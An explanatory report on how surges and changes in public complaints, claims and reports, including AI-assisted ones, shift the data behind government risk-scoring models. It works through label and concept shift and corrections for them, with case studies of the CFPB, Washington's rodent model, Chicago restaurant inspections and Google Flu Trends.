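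Caseloads in some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, rose by 55% in 2025, and the courts attribute the rise largely to AI-generated claims. Some letters to the courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. Most of the 84 cases involve ordinary people acting in good faith, so they belong with the second and third changes in the housing example. A few involve false submissions, such as AI-generated medical certificates in applications for a Brazilian disability benefit.

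This design can't show that AI caused the surges, because a case entered the dataset only if someone had already blamed AI. The dataset also leaves out services where people could use AI just as easily but demand did not rise. Only 25 cases have volume figures over several years, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Policy changes and economic conditions also affect demand. Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge these limits and make no causal claim.

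The percentages also do not apply to government services in general. The 90% figure for complexity may be high partly because officials can recognise AI-written prose in a long letter. A short form completed with AI may look like any other, so officials will have less reason to attribute an increase to AI.

Schmitz and colleagues argue that if AI is not involved, many officials and outside sources in different countries must have made the same mistake independently. This is partly persuasive, but the mistakes need not be independent. Officials in all these countries have read similar news about AI, and an overloaded office may be quick to attribute a surge to something outside its control. AI still seems likely to have contributed to many of the surges, particularly where the text itself changed. How much it contributed is unknown, and the study did not measure the effect on any risk score.

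### Six million complaints a year

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency, has accepted complaints about banks, lenders and other financial companies since 2011. It sends most of them to the company concerned and records the company's response. Its public database contains both the complaints and their outcomes, so researchers can use it to train models and to track how the complaints change over time.

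The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) received about 352,400 complaints in 2019, 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). Most of the growth came from complaints about credit reporting, such as disputes over a debt on someone's credit report. These rose from about 150,000 in 2019 (roughly 43% of all complaints) to 5.8 million in 2025 (88%). Other complaints rose from about 200,000 to 830,000. A model trained on the 2019 data would have learned mostly from kinds of complaint that made up only an eighth of the total in 2025.

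The CFPB names several overlapping causes:

- Credit repair firms, which charge people to improve their credit scores, use the complaint process as a tool of their business.
- Social media influencers encourage their followers to complain.
- AI tools may act on a person's behalf.
- New businesses try to raise credit scores by disputing accurate information.

The agency does not say how much each of these contributed. WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026) mentions two less suspicious explanations. More people may know they can complain, and people on tight budgets may be less willing to overlook a wrongful charge.

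A credit repair firm can submit a false complaint on behalf of a real customer. The customer may have asked the firm to complain, but the debt the firm disputes may be genuine. An identity check would confirm that the customer exists without detecting the false claim.

Companies returned about 469,800 complaints in 2025 because they suspected fraud, or about 8% of those the agency sent them. A single national credit bureau made more than 90% of these returns, probably because it labelled complaints as fraud more readily than other companies did, although it may have received far more fraudulent complaints. The predictions of a model trained on these labels would therefore depend heavily on how that bureau applies them. Companies also returned about 302,200 complaints as duplicates, which the agency leaves out of its totals.

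Many of the additional complaints did get results. In 2025, the three national credit bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief, such as correcting an error on a credit report, up from 1.3 million in 2024. However, the increase is hard to interpret because the agency later found that companies had been using different definitions of this relief.

### Copied text and AI-assisted text

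The complaints have also become more repetitive. Frank on Fraud's *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database* used the AI model Claude to search the published complaint narratives, which are people's own accounts of what happened, for exact copies. The share of narratives that matched another word for word rose from 3.2% in 2015 to 59.3%, or more than 724,000, in 2025. This is one blogger's analysis, and the figures imply that the agency published only about 1.2 million narratives for 2025, less than a fifth of that year's complaints. Identical wording shows that people or firms used a template, but some of the people who used one may have had a real error on their credit report.

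AI assistance usually makes wording more varied, because a language model can write a different letter for each person. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated how common AI assistance was in 687,241 CFPB complaints. Their statistical method estimates the share of text in a large collection that AI wrote or heavily edited, but it is not meant to show whether a particular person used AI.

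Before ChatGPT's release, when the true share must have been close to zero, the method gave an estimate of 1.5%, which is its false-positive baseline. The estimate rose to 15.3% by August 2023 and 17.7% by August 2024, and the baseline is far too small to explain that increase. The slower growth in the second year could mean that people stopped adopting the tools or that newer models became harder to detect. The estimates end before the number of complaints doubled in 2025, so they can't be applied to current complaints.

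The estimated share of AI-written text settled at 18.2% in highly urban areas, compared with 10.9% elsewhere. It was also slightly higher in areas where fewer people had a bachelor's degree, at 19.9% compared with 17.4%. In New York's 311 data, by contrast, neighbourhoods with more graduates had higher reporting rates. AI tools may therefore be changing the wording most in some of the places that have tended to report less. The share varied more between states, from 2.6% in West Virginia to 29.2% in Arkansas, but the most extreme figures come from states with few complaints and may partly be noise.

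### Does AI-assisted wording win relief?

Wording matters most when a model uses the text of complaints. In *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) built such a model to predict whether a company will pay the customer money. They used 176,942 complaints, mainly about checking and savings accounts, and about 15% led to a payment. The model's inputs included the complaint's text and topics, the company and the state. They trained it on earlier complaints and tested it on later ones, where it reached an AUC of 0.78.

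There is some evidence that AI-assisted complaints are more likely to obtain relief. Sang and Bae, cited by Wang and colleagues, found this in both observational data and experiments. The experimental result makes it more likely that the wording itself helps, because the observational result alone could mean that people with stronger cases are more likely to use AI.

The effect on a model depends on why well-written complaints succeed. Suppose that before AI tools, 100 of 1,000 complaints are well written, and companies pay 30 of these and 90 of the 900 plainly written ones. The model learns that the chance of payment is 30% for good writing and 10% for plain writing. Then half of the plain writers start using AI, so 550 complaints are now well written.

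If wording doesn't affect whom companies pay, they pay the same 120 people as before. Now 75 of those people are among the 550 with well-written complaints, so the true payment rate in this group is about 14%. The model still predicts 30%, more than twice that.

If good wording does persuade companies, they might pay 165 of the 550 (30%) and 45 of the remaining plain writers. The model's predictions of payment would still be correct, but the number of people paid would rise from 120 to 210 even though the banks treated no one worse than before. Wang and colleagues suggest that regulators could use relief predictions to monitor consumer harm. In this example, a regulator who did so would see a 75% rise in harm when harm had not increased.

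Sang and Bae's findings point towards the second case, at least for now. Companies might later learn to ignore polished language, which would move the outcome towards the first.

Wang and colleagues found that the proportion of complaints ending in payment declined between 2018 and 2026 at most of the large institutions they examined. At JPMorgan Chase, it fell from roughly 35–45% to below 15%. The decline began years before ChatGPT, so something other than AI-assisted writing must have started it. Sang and Bae's result is compatible with this decline, because AI-assisted complaints could get relief more often than others even while relief rates fall for both.

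### The complaint process changes in 2026

The CFPB then changed its complaint system. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System* (25 June 2026) calls the revision one of the most significant since the agency began taking complaints. People who create an account must now verify an email address and a mobile phone number. The form has new categories for people who complain on someone else's behalf, and a notice tells consumers to dispute errors directly with the credit bureau before complaining to the agency.

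Consumer advocates object to the last change. In the National Association of Consumer Advocates' *Trump Vought Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Takes Steps to Reduce the Number of People Who Seek Help*, Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center calls it an apparent "effort to stifle complaints". She argues that the law creating the agency does not require people to go to a credit bureau first. If complaints fall after the change, nobody will be able to tell from the numbers alone whether the agency has deterred credit repair firms or people with real errors on their reports.

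The agency also gave companies a new manual that explains which category to use when they close a complaint. This should make recorded outcomes more consistent, but also less comparable with older records. Suppose a company used to record every written reply as non-monetary relief and now does so only when it corrects something. A model trained on the old records would overestimate how often that company gives relief, even if the company treats its customers as before.

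Frank on Fraud reports that the CFPB has decided to stop publishing complaint narratives because they give only the consumer's side. Without new narratives, outside researchers could not repeat Liang and colleagues' estimate on new complaints, or check whether a model like Wang and colleagues' still works on text written after the change.

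## How does a change in the input produce wrong scores?

Suppose a city office uses a model to triage hazard reports from the public. In a typical month it receives 1,000 reports, of which 100 (10%) are serious. The model flags 80 of the serious reports and 90 of the 900 minor ones, so 80 of its 170 flags (47%) are for serious hazards.

The city then launches an app, which brings in another 1,000 reports a month, all minor. Later, people who report serious hazards start wording their reports differently, perhaps because the app's form leaves room for only a few words. The model now catches 60 of the 100 serious reports instead of 80.

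| | At the start | After the app | After the change in wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Serious reports | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Flags | 170 | 270 | 250 |
| Serious reports flagged | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Share of flags that are serious | 47% | 30% | 24% |
| Share of unflagged reports that are serious | 2.4% | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Overall accuracy | 89% | 89.5% | 88.5% |

The app causes label shift if its minor reports look like the ones the office already received. Serious reports now make up 5% of the total, but the model still flags 80% of them and 10% of the minor ones. The flags are less reliable only because there are more minor reports to flag by mistake. If staff have time for 170 checks a month and take the flags in order of arrival, they will now find about 50 serious hazards instead of 80.

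The change in wording alters P(X|Y), the distribution of reports people send in when a hazard is serious. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) calls this conditional covariate shift. It is also concept shift, because wording that used to suggest a minor problem is now more likely to describe a serious one.

Overall accuracy barely changes throughout, since most reports are minor and the model correctly leaves most of those unflagged. An inspector who sampled the unflagged reports at the start and again at the end would not notice the problem either, because the share of serious reports among them is almost the same (2.4% and 2.3%). But the office now misses 40 serious hazards a month instead of 20.

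### Label shift and the odds correction

Label shift also makes the scores themselves wrong. Suppose that before the app, 36 reports a month scored 0.50 and 18 of them were serious, so the model was well calibrated at that score. The app raises the number of minor reports from 900 to 1,900 a month, and the number of minor reports at each score grows in proportion. Now 38 minor reports and still 18 serious ones score 0.50 each month. Only 18 of the 56, or 32%, are serious, but the model still gives each of them 0.50.

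Even the best possible classifier for the old population needs a correction when the share of each outcome changes. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows this using simulated data with known probabilities.

If the office knows the new share of serious reports, it can correct the scores without retraining the model. The correction uses odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a report is serious are its likelihood ratio (how much more often serious reports look like this than minor ones do) multiplied by the prior odds, which are the odds that any report is serious. Label shift changes the prior odds and leaves the likelihood ratio as it was, so

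new odds = old odds × (new prior odds ÷ old prior odds)

When prevalence falls from 10% to 5%, the prior odds fall from 0.10/0.90 (about 0.111) to 0.05/0.95 (about 0.053), a ratio of 0.474. A score of 0.50 has odds of 1, so its new odds are 0.474 and its new probability is 0.474/1.474, or about 0.32, which matches the count above. A score of 0.90 becomes 0.81, and a score of 0.10 becomes 0.05.

Label shift leaves the reports in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) points out that if a model's AUC on new cases differs from its old AUC by more than chance would explain, label shift can't be the only change.

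The correction doesn't make the model better at telling serious reports from minor ones. If the office flags every report with a corrected probability of at least 0.50, a report now needs an original score of about 0.68 to qualify. Staff would get fewer false alarms but miss more serious hazards.

The office needs an old and a new prevalence figure for the correction. For a trained classifier, the old figure is the prevalence in its training data, according to *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026). The new figure is harder to find if nobody has checked the recent reports, though statisticians can estimate it under some assumptions. The paper also notes that a score of exactly zero stays at zero, because the correction multiplies it.

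The original scores also have to be well calibrated, and Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) say in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that modern neural networks' scores are not. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that the correction leaves any existing error in the logarithm of the odds unchanged. For example, if the model gave a report 0.50 when the true probability was 0.60, its odds were too low by a factor of 1.5. After the correction, the score is 0.32 and the true probability is 0.42, so the odds are still too low by the same factor.

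A bigger risk is applying the correction when something other than prevalence has changed. After the change in wording, the correction would predict that 30% of flagged reports and 1.2% of unflagged ones are serious, but the true figures are 24% and 2.3%. For the unflagged reports, the office's old estimate of 2.4% was closer.

### Edge cases and what averages hide

*Shift Happens* (2021) notes that a classifier can perform worse under covariate shift unless it was already the best possible one. A correct score stays correct whatever the mix of cases, but real models usually have larger errors on some kinds of case than on others, and the kinds that were rare in the training data often have some of the largest errors.

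Scores for rare kinds of report are less accurate partly because of chance. If 20% of reports of some kind are serious and the training data contain 1,000 reports of that kind, the serious share in the data will typically be off by about 1 percentage point. With only 10 reports, it will typically be off by about 13. Training also minimises the total error over all cases, so it usually produces a weight that suits 990 common reports even if it suits the 10 rare ones badly.

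For a kind of report that never appeared in training, the score depends entirely on features it shares with other kinds. If most past reports that mentioned smoke turned out to be about barbecues, the model will probably give a low score to the first report of a smoking e-bike battery. Logistic regression produces this score with no sign that the case is unfamiliar.

Such errors hardly affect average accuracy while the cases are rare. Suppose the model is right about 50% of the cases in one group and 90% of all other cases. If the group makes up 2% of cases, overall accuracy is 0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 90% = 89.2%. If the group grows to 15% of cases, overall accuracy falls to 84%, even though the model's accuracy on both kinds of case is unchanged.

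The problem would have been hard to find earlier. An office that checked 1,000 random cases would have seen only about 20 from the small group. The gap between 89.2% and the 90% it might have expected is smaller than the typical sampling error of about 1 point for 1,000 cases.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, describe a hypothetical model for predicting hospital readmissions that is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% accurate in another. The difference may not matter clinically, but accuracy could still fall much more for one group of patients. They designed a two-stage statistical test to look for such groups. The first stage checks whether accuracy has fallen by more than a set tolerance in any group above a minimum size. It does this separately for changes in the mix of cases and changes in the link between input and outcome. If it finds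 such a group, the second stage tests which variables could explain the fall.

The separate checks are useful because each change may harm different groups and need a different repair. An expert has to choose the tolerance and the minimum group size in advance, so that staff don't start ignoring alarms about trivial changes. But this means the test doesn't cover groups below the minimum size, and a new kind of public report will usually start out below it.

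### Splitting a loss of accuracy into its causes

When a model gets worse, its operator needs to know how much of the decline comes from a different mix of cases and how much from a changed link between input and outcome. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method for separating the two. Nobody can tell whether the link has changed for a kind of case that appears only in the new data, so the method compares the link only on cases that are reasonably common in both periods.

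Suppose the triage office receives three kinds of report, with these invented shares and error rates:

| Kind of report | Old share | New share | Old error rate | New error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potholes | 80% | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| Loose cables | 20% | 40% | 20% | 35% |
| E-bike batteries | 0% | 20% | – | 50% |

The overall error rate rises from 8% to 26%. To split the 18 points, the method builds an artificial "shared" mix. If p is a kind's old share and q its new share, its weight in the shared mix is proportional to pq/(p + q). Potholes then make up two thirds of the shared mix, cables one third and batteries none of it. The calculation moves from the old data to the new in three steps:

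- Change the mix from old to shared, but keep the old error rates. The error rises from 8% to 10%, because cables were always harder than potholes and there are now more of them.
- Keep the shared mix, but switch to the new error rates. The error rises from 10% to 15%. These 5 points are due to the changed link, since the mix is the same before and after.
- Change the mix from shared to new. The error rises from 15% to 26%, because batteries appear and cables become more common still.

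With P for the old data, Q for the new, S for the shared mix, and R for the error rate at each kind of input, the same sum is

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

Cai and colleagues warn that the division between the two mix terms can be somewhat arbitrary, so in this example it is safer to add them and say that 13 points come from the mix and 5 from the link.

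Real cases have many features and don't divide clearly into three kinds, so the method trains a second classifier to predict whether a case is old or new. It gives the most weight to cases that the classifier can't clearly identify as either. The method also needs known outcomes for some of the new cases, but fewer than training a new model would require.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on US census data, with a model that predicts whether a person has a job. They created each shift themselves, so they knew what the method ought to find:

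- A missing feature. They left education out of a model for West Virginia and applied it to Maryland, where people tend to have more education. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% accurate in Maryland, and the method attributed a substantial part of the loss to a changed link. Adding education to the model raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.
- A missing group. They trained a model only on people aged 25 or under, and it was 66% accurate on the whole population. The method attributed most of the loss to cases that were rare or absent in training. A new model with data from all ages reached 73%.
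- A group that was too small. They included older people in the training data, but too few of them. The model was 69% accurate on the whole population. The team then gave the older people more weight, without collecting any new data, and accuracy rose to 80%.

The right remedy depends on what has changed. Reweighting works when the old data contain enough examples of the cases that have become common. It can't supply examples of e-bike batteries if there were none. If the link between input and outcome has changed, reweighting only gives more weight to out-of-date outcomes, and the model needs new outcomes or a feature that explains the change.

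Cai and colleagues used satellite images to test a training technique that makes old and new images hard to tell apart inside the model. As intended, the technique reduced the loss of accuracy caused by the change in the mix of images. But it increased the loss caused by the change in the link between images and their correct labels, and the model was no more accurate on the new images than an ordinary one.

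In the census tests, the researchers knew which feature was missing. The method can show an operator that the link has changed, but a person still has to work out why.

### When the missing fact is who sent the report

In the Maryland example, education affected employment in the same way as before. The link appeared to change only because the distribution of education was different and the model had no record of education. Public input can have the same problem, because agencies often know little about the people who send it.

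Suppose the office receives reports of a gas smell from building managers and residents. Managers' reports are serious 60% of the time, and residents' reports are serious 20% of the time. If each group sends half the reports and the office doesn't record who sent them, the model learns a risk of 40%. The app then makes reporting easier for residents, who now send 90% of the reports. The true risk falls to 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20% = 24%.

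The model is now badly wrong about gas smells, although managers and residents are each as reliable as before. If its data had included the type of sender, the change would have been covariate shift, and its scores of 60% and 20% would still be right. Whether a change counts as covariate shift or concept shift therefore depends partly on what the agency records.

Reddy and colleagues show that when an unrecorded factor affects both the input and the outcome, a change in that factor can produce label, covariate and concept shift at once. In one simulation, the outcome rises with the input within every setting, but a model fitted to the pooled data predicts that it falls. Adding a feature that carried information about the unrecorded factor improved predictions in new settings. For public reports, the channel and time of a report might serve as such features, though an agency would have to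 test this.

### Is the mix or the link more likely to change?

Most of the evidence comes from tabular data (records with a fixed set of fields), and none of the studies below used complaints or consultation responses. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues applied Cai and colleagues' method to census and traffic data. They examined 169 pairs of places or periods where a model lost more than 8 percentage points of accuracy when it was moved from one to the other. A changed link between the inputs and the outcome was the main cause in at least 80% of the pairs (the paper gives both 80% and 87%).

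Later work by overlapping teams had similar results. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last revised August 2025) is a version of the same study extended to eight datasets, and it again found that changed links between inputs and outcomes were the most common kind of shift. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined 7,650 cases of moving a model from one US state to another, across three census tasks, and found mainly changed links there too.

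These results are of limited use for understanding drift, because nearly all of the comparisons are between places, while a deployed model usually stays in one place as time passes. Liu, Wang and colleagues highlight one comparison over time, in which a model predicts whether people on low incomes have public health insurance. Between 2010 and 2017, its accuracy fell by 6.4 points, and only 13% of that loss came from a changed link. One example can't show that drift usually comes from a changed mix, but it is a good reason not to assume that the 80% figure applies to drift.

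Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, seem to have reached a different conclusion. They compared models on 15 tasks, such as predicting hospital readmission or loan repayment, where the test cases came from a different group than the training cases. Models lost more accuracy on tasks where the share of positive outcomes differed more between the two groups, with a correlation of 0.71. They found no clear relationship between the loss and their measures of covariate shift or concept shift.

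The two findings may be partly compatible. Cai and colleagues' method, as Liu, Wang and colleagues applied it, has no separate category for label shift. When the app halved the share of serious reports, the true risk at a score of 0.50 fell to 0.32. P(Y|X) therefore changed too, and the method would count at least some of the resulting loss as a changed link. Some of the changed links in the census data could therefore be changes in prevalence. If so, the odds correction would recover part of the lost accuracy, but neither team tested this directly. Gardner and colleagues tested training methods meant to protect against label shift and found that they often reduced accuracy, but their models had no information about the new prevalence, which the odds correction requires.

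An agency should probably expect a mixture of the three types of shift. Gardner and colleagues say that almost all real shifts combine them in unknown proportions, and *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) says the same of changes over time. *Drift Happens* (2026) adds that the balance of topics and categories often changes in long-running collections of text.

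One event can cause a mixture of changes. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* describes a US online retailer that built a model to predict which new customers would not buy again within a year. The training data covered people who first bought between January and September 2012. In October 2012 the retailer launched a "buy one, get two free" offer, far more generous than its earlier discounts, and it attracted a different kind of customer. The link between discounts and repeat purchases also changed. Customers who received large discounts by email were less likely to buy again before the promotion, but more likely to afterwards.

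The model was already out of date when the retailer began using it in October 2013, because the developers had left out everyone who joined after the promotion, as a full year had not yet passed. The model's AUC on the new customers was about 0.05 lower than before. A city that runs a publicity campaign could have the same problem if its inspections take months.

With public input, the likelihood of changed links depends largely on what the model predicts. Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest that changed links are less common in language tasks because the text usually contains most of what is needed to give the right answer. That is plausible for a tool that sorts consultation responses into support and opposition, since the answer is in the response. It is much less plausible for a risk score that uses complaints, because whether a reported boiler is broken depends on facts about the building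 and the sender that may not be on record. Such scores are therefore likely to behave more like the census models, although nobody has measured this.

If the link has changed, even a few new outcomes can help. Zeng and colleagues used a language model to turn census records into numerical features and trained a small neural network on them. For one of the three tasks, they adjusted the network using 32 cases from the new state. Its F1 score, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, rose by an average of 1.2 points across all the moves between states, and by 5.4 points in the 500 where the link had changed most. They used another 32 cases to choose the settings, so the method needed 64 checked cases in total, which most inspection teams could manage.

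### Shifts that do no harm

Many changes in public input have little effect on the scores. If complaints get longer but the model doesn't use their length or anything related to it, the scores stay the same. If people report potholes instead of broken street lights and the model is equally accurate on both, overall accuracy doesn't change. A shift towards easier cases can even improve it. In the three-part example above, a month with only pothole reports would have an error rate of 5% instead of 8%.

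The harm also depends on how the agency uses the score. Label shift does not make the ranking worse, so staff who work down a list can keep using it, but they will have to read more minor reports to find the same number of serious ones.

Demographic differences between the people a model is trained on and the people it scores don't always make it much less accurate. Liu, Wang and colleagues took five datasets often used in fairness research, including census records and the COMPAS criminal justice data. They trained a model on the largest demographic group, such as white men, and tested it on the smallest, such as non-white women. They compared its errors with those of the best model of the same type for the smaller group. The difference was small in all five datasets, so the link between input and outcome seems to have been largely the same for both groups.

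That comparison doesn't show that the model was equally accurate for both groups. If the recorded features are poor predictors of non-white women's outcomes, even the best available model for them will make many errors, and the difference between the two models will still be small. The comparison is also valid only if the recorded outcomes are correct, which would be unsafe to assume with public reports because so many problems go unreported.

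## How much accuracy have models lost in practice, and how fast?

No published study seems to have measured the accuracy of a risk score based on public reports in each of several years. The closest evidence comes from three models. One predicts where inspectors will find rat burrows in Washington, D.C., another sets the order of restaurant inspections in Chicago, and the third, Google Flu Trends, estimated flu levels from web searches. Researchers have measured more directly how models lose accuracy in medicine and text classification, but few of those models use public input, so an agency can't assume that its score will lose accuracy at the same speed.

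### Washington's rodent model

When a Washington resident reports rats through 311, inspectors generally check the whole block for burrows. Data scientists working for the city used the inspection results to build a model that they hoped would find unreported infestations. *A Cautionary Tail* (Casey, Wilson and Yokum, 2018) describes how they built the model and tested it in the field.

The model's developers knew that some neighbourhoods use 311 less than others, so they trained it to predict whether inspectors would find burrows after a request, instead of where requests would come from. They also left out every feature based on past requests and used facts about each block, such as its population density, the age of its buildings and the condition of its alleys. But the training data could only include blocks where somebody had asked for an inspection, and fewer than 30% of the city's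 blocks had a request between August 2015 and August 2017.

The model did well on such blocks. For each month over a year, the team trained it on all earlier data and tested it on the following three months. The average AUC was 0.70. Inspectors found burrows at an average of about 75 of the 100 highest-scoring blocks, compared with 46% of all inspections.

In October and November 2017, inspectors also visited 100 places with predicted probabilities between 50% and 90%, whether or not anyone had complained about them. Casey and colleagues compared the results with those of new requests from the same six weeks:

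| Predicted chance of burrows | Burrows found after new requests | Burrows found in field test |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 56% | 48% |
| 80–90% | 74% | 46% |

The model was as accurate for new requests as in the earlier tests, with an AUC of 0.71. In the field test, places with high scores were no more likely to have burrows than places with middling scores.

Inspectors found burrows at 48 of the 100 places. If the scores were spread evenly between 50% and 90%, they should have found burrows at about 70. The typical sampling error for 100 inspections is about 5, so chance can't explain the gap. It is less certain that the scores were useless for ranking these places, because each row of the table would rest on only about 25 field inspections. If the true difference between the two rows had been 18 points, as it was for new requests, chance would still have produced a difference this small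 about one time in fifteen.

The field test also used code enforcement staff rather than the certified pest controllers who answer 311 requests. This difference probably explains little of the shortfall. During the test, residents happened to complain about 25 of the 100 places, so both teams inspected them. The pest controllers found burrows at 16 and the code inspectors at 14. The two teams agreed on only 17 of the 25, though, so a single visit is a rough guide to whether a place has rats.

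A more likely explanation is that a request is itself evidence of rats, since people usually call because they have seen one. Among similar blocks of old buildings, those with a complaint are then more likely to have burrows. The field test fits this explanation, although the numbers are too small to be sure. The code inspectors found burrows at 14 of the 25 places that residents complained about (56%) and at 34 of the other 75 (45%).

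The model's failure in the field had little to do with age, because the test began only weeks after the training data ended. Its accuracy on new requests held up even though annual rodent requests had more than doubled, from 2,123 in fiscal year 2015 to 5,015 in 2017, which is mildly reassuring about growth in public input. But each test used a freshly trained model and looked no more than three months ahead, so a model that went years without retraining might have done worse. By 2021 the city was receiving over 11,000 rodent requests a year, according to a University of Pennsylvania student project (2023), and nobody seems to have tested the 2017 model on them.

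The city's rodent team decided not to use the model to send inspectors to places without complaints. According to The Lab @ DC's *Can we predict where to find rats?*, the model was very good at picking out the complaints most likely to lead inspectors to a burrow, but the team did not think this would improve its work much.

There is a similar gap in New York's data, across more kinds of problem. Balachandar and colleagues trained one model on residents' reports alone and another on both reports and inspection ratings. The reports-only model was far worse at predicting ratings but better at predicting future reports, with a correlation of 0.54 compared with 0.24. An agency that tested both models only against future reports would have chosen the reports-only model, even though it was much worse at finding bad conditions.

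### Chicago's restaurant model

Chicago's health department began using a model in 2015 to decide which restaurants its inspectors should visit first. The developers trained it on 17,075 routine inspections from September 2011 to April 2014. In 14.1% of these, inspectors found at least one critical violation, an immediate health hazard such as food kept at an unsafe temperature.

The developers then tested the model on 1,637 inspections from September and October 2014. Inspectors visited the restaurants in their normal order, and the developers later calculated what would have happened if the inspectors had gone from the highest score to the lowest. According to the City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting*, 258 restaurants had a critical violation. Inspectors found 141 of them (55%) in the first half of the test and would have found 178 (69%) using the model's order.

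Kannan and colleagues report in their reanalysis that inspectors in this simulation reached restaurants with critical violations 7.4 days earlier on average. The standard deviation was 25 days, and inspectors would have reached some of these restaurants later than they actually did. The simulation assumed that a violation found on one day would have been there on any other day of the two months. Kannan and colleagues doubt this for food-temperature violations, which were more common in summer.

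Public input enters this model through complaints about sanitation and requests to replace garbage carts, which have weights of 0.002 and −0.004. These weights aren't directly comparable with the 0.427 for a critical violation at the last inspection, because the developers did not put the features on a common scale. The day's high temperature, for example, has a weight of only 0.005, but the model adds 0.30 more for a 90°F day than for a 30°F day (60 × 0.005), as much as it adds for a serious violation (the level below critical) at the last inspection. For sanitation complaints to make the same difference between two restaurants, the intensity of complaints near them would have to differ by about 150. Estimating how far a change in complaining would move the scores therefore requires knowing how much this intensity varies across the city, as well as the weight.

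The model's largest weights are for the inspectors. To protect their identities, the department sorted them into six colour-named groups by how often they cited critical violations. Inspectors in the purple group cited critical violations in 40.6% of their inspections, and those in the brown group in 2.4%. The model gives purple a weight of 1.555 and brown −1.306. If two restaurants are otherwise identical, the predicted odds of a critical violation are therefore e^2.861, or about 17, times as high with a purple inspector as with a brown one. In the simulated schedule, all 99 restaurants with purple inspectors were among the first 234 of the 1,637 inspections, and 43 of them had a critical violation.

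Kannan and colleagues say that this feature records who last inspected the restaurant. Singh and colleagues say it records who carries out the current visit, and the City of Chicago lists it as "inspector assigned". In either case, the score depends heavily on inspectors' habits. Singh and colleagues looked at restaurants that more than one group had visited and confirmed that the gap came from the inspectors rather than the restaurants they visited.

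They also warn that some of the simulated gain may not be real. The simulation keeps each restaurant's inspector but moves the strictest inspectors' visits to the front of the schedule. In practice, those inspectors would have far too many visits at the start and few later, while the others waited.

The model can also become out of date because it depends on inspectors. If a strict inspector retires, or new training makes lenient ones stricter, the scores can become wrong even if the restaurants and what residents complain about stay the same.

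Kannan and colleagues compared inspections before and after the restaurant inspection model was introduced. They reasoned that if the model helped inspectors catch problems earlier, inspections prompted by complaints should find violations at the same rate as before or less often. Instead, the rate rose in both routine and complaint inspections. They suggest that restaurants opening and closing had changed the mix of restaurants, or that inspectors had become stricter. Department staff told them that changes to the inspection programme, made after feedback from the state health department, could explain the rise. Inspectors may also look harder at a restaurant when they see it near the top of the schedule.

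The rise may have been large. From November 2016 to March 2017, inspectors found a violation in 22.7% of routine inspections, compared with 14.1% in the training data. The two figures may not count the same violations, but the season is unlikely to explain the difference, because temperature violations are less common in winter. If this was pure label shift, the odds correction would raise a score of 20% to 31%. An even rise like that would not matter much in Chicago, which uses the scores only to order its visits. But if some inspectors became stricter than others, the order would also be wrong. Neither reanalysis tested the ranking on inspections after 2014.

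In July 2018 the city adopted a new food code, which replaced the old categories of critical, serious and minor violations. The model predicted whether an inspection would find at least one of 14 critical violations under the old code, an outcome that no longer existed. The department could retrain the model, but a year later it still had few inspection results under the new code, because it inspects some restaurants only once every year or two. Kannan and colleagues recommend matching the old violations to the new ones so that the older inspections remain usable.

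The study does not isolate drift in complaints. That would require measuring the ranking's accuracy year by year, with and without the complaint features, while allowing for changes in inspectors and rules.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends has the best-known record of errors of any model based on the public's behaviour. It used Google searches to estimate what share of doctor visits were for flu-like illness, one to two weeks before the CDC published its own figure. Searches are public input only in a loose sense, because nobody submits them to an agency, and Flu Trends scored the whole population instead of individual cases. But its estimates depended on what millions of people chose to type, and they could be checked every week against the official figure.

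To build the first version of Google Flu Trends, Google's engineers looked through 50 million search terms for those whose popularity best matched 1,152 official flu figures. With so many terms and so few figures, some terms will match by coincidence or because they also peak in winter. The engineers removed some of these by hand, including searches about high school basketball, but any that remained could have made the model respond to the season as well as to flu.

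Flu Trends made its first large error in 2009, when it did not detect the first US wave of the H1N1 (swine flu) pandemic, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. *When Google got flu wrong*, a 2013 news article in Nature, says that researchers attributed this to unusual search behaviour during the pandemic. Google produced an updated model that September, which estimated the second wave better. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) says the updated model used data from the start of the pandemic.

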